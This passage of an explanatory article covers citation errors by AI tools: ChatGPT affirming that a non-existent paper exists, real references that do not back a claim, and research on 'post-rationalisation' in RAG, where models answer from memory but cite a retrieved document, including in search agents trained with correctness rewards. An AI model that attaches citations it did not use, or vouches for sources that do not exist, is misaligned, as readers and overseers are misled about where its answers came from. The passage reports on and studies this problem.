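Search can also bring in false references from the web. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the non-existent paper with 43 citations, it answered that the paper existed and pointed to a web page that only cited it. A reference in another paper's list is therefore poor evidence that the work exists.

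### Real references that don't support the claim

Checking that a paper exists is much easier than checking that it supports a statement, and neither audit attempted the second. Zhao and colleagues say that real references that don't support the claim are the more common problem, but they didn't measure this themselves. People also make this error without a model, often because they haven't read the paper. In Xu's survey, 13 of 75 researchers who used AI tools said they had cited a tool-suggested paper without reading its full text.

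Even a reference that supports a statement may have played no part in producing it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the answer depended on the document. Suppose a model has learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and it answers from its weights but cites a document from its search results. The citation is unfaithful even if the document states this fact, and it is also incorrect if the document only mentions Berlin. The paper calls both cases post-rationalisation.

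A reader can test whether a citation is correct by opening the document. Testing whether it is faithful, meaning that the model used the document to produce its answer, requires access to the system, for example to remove the document and see whether the answer changes. A change would be evidence that the model had used the document, but the absence of one would be harder to interpret, because another retrieved page might contain the same fact.

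Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured this on four sets of questions and found that about one citation in seven was unfaithful when the questions were based on Wikipedia. Models can often answer such questions from memory, which may make post-rationalisation more likely than it would be for questions about obscure papers.

They also compared an ordinary chat model with three search agents that developers had trained from it by rewarding correct answers. Two of the agents attached citations afterwards about as often as the original model, and one did so slightly more. This makes sense because a correct answer earns the same reward whether it comes from the weights or the cited page.
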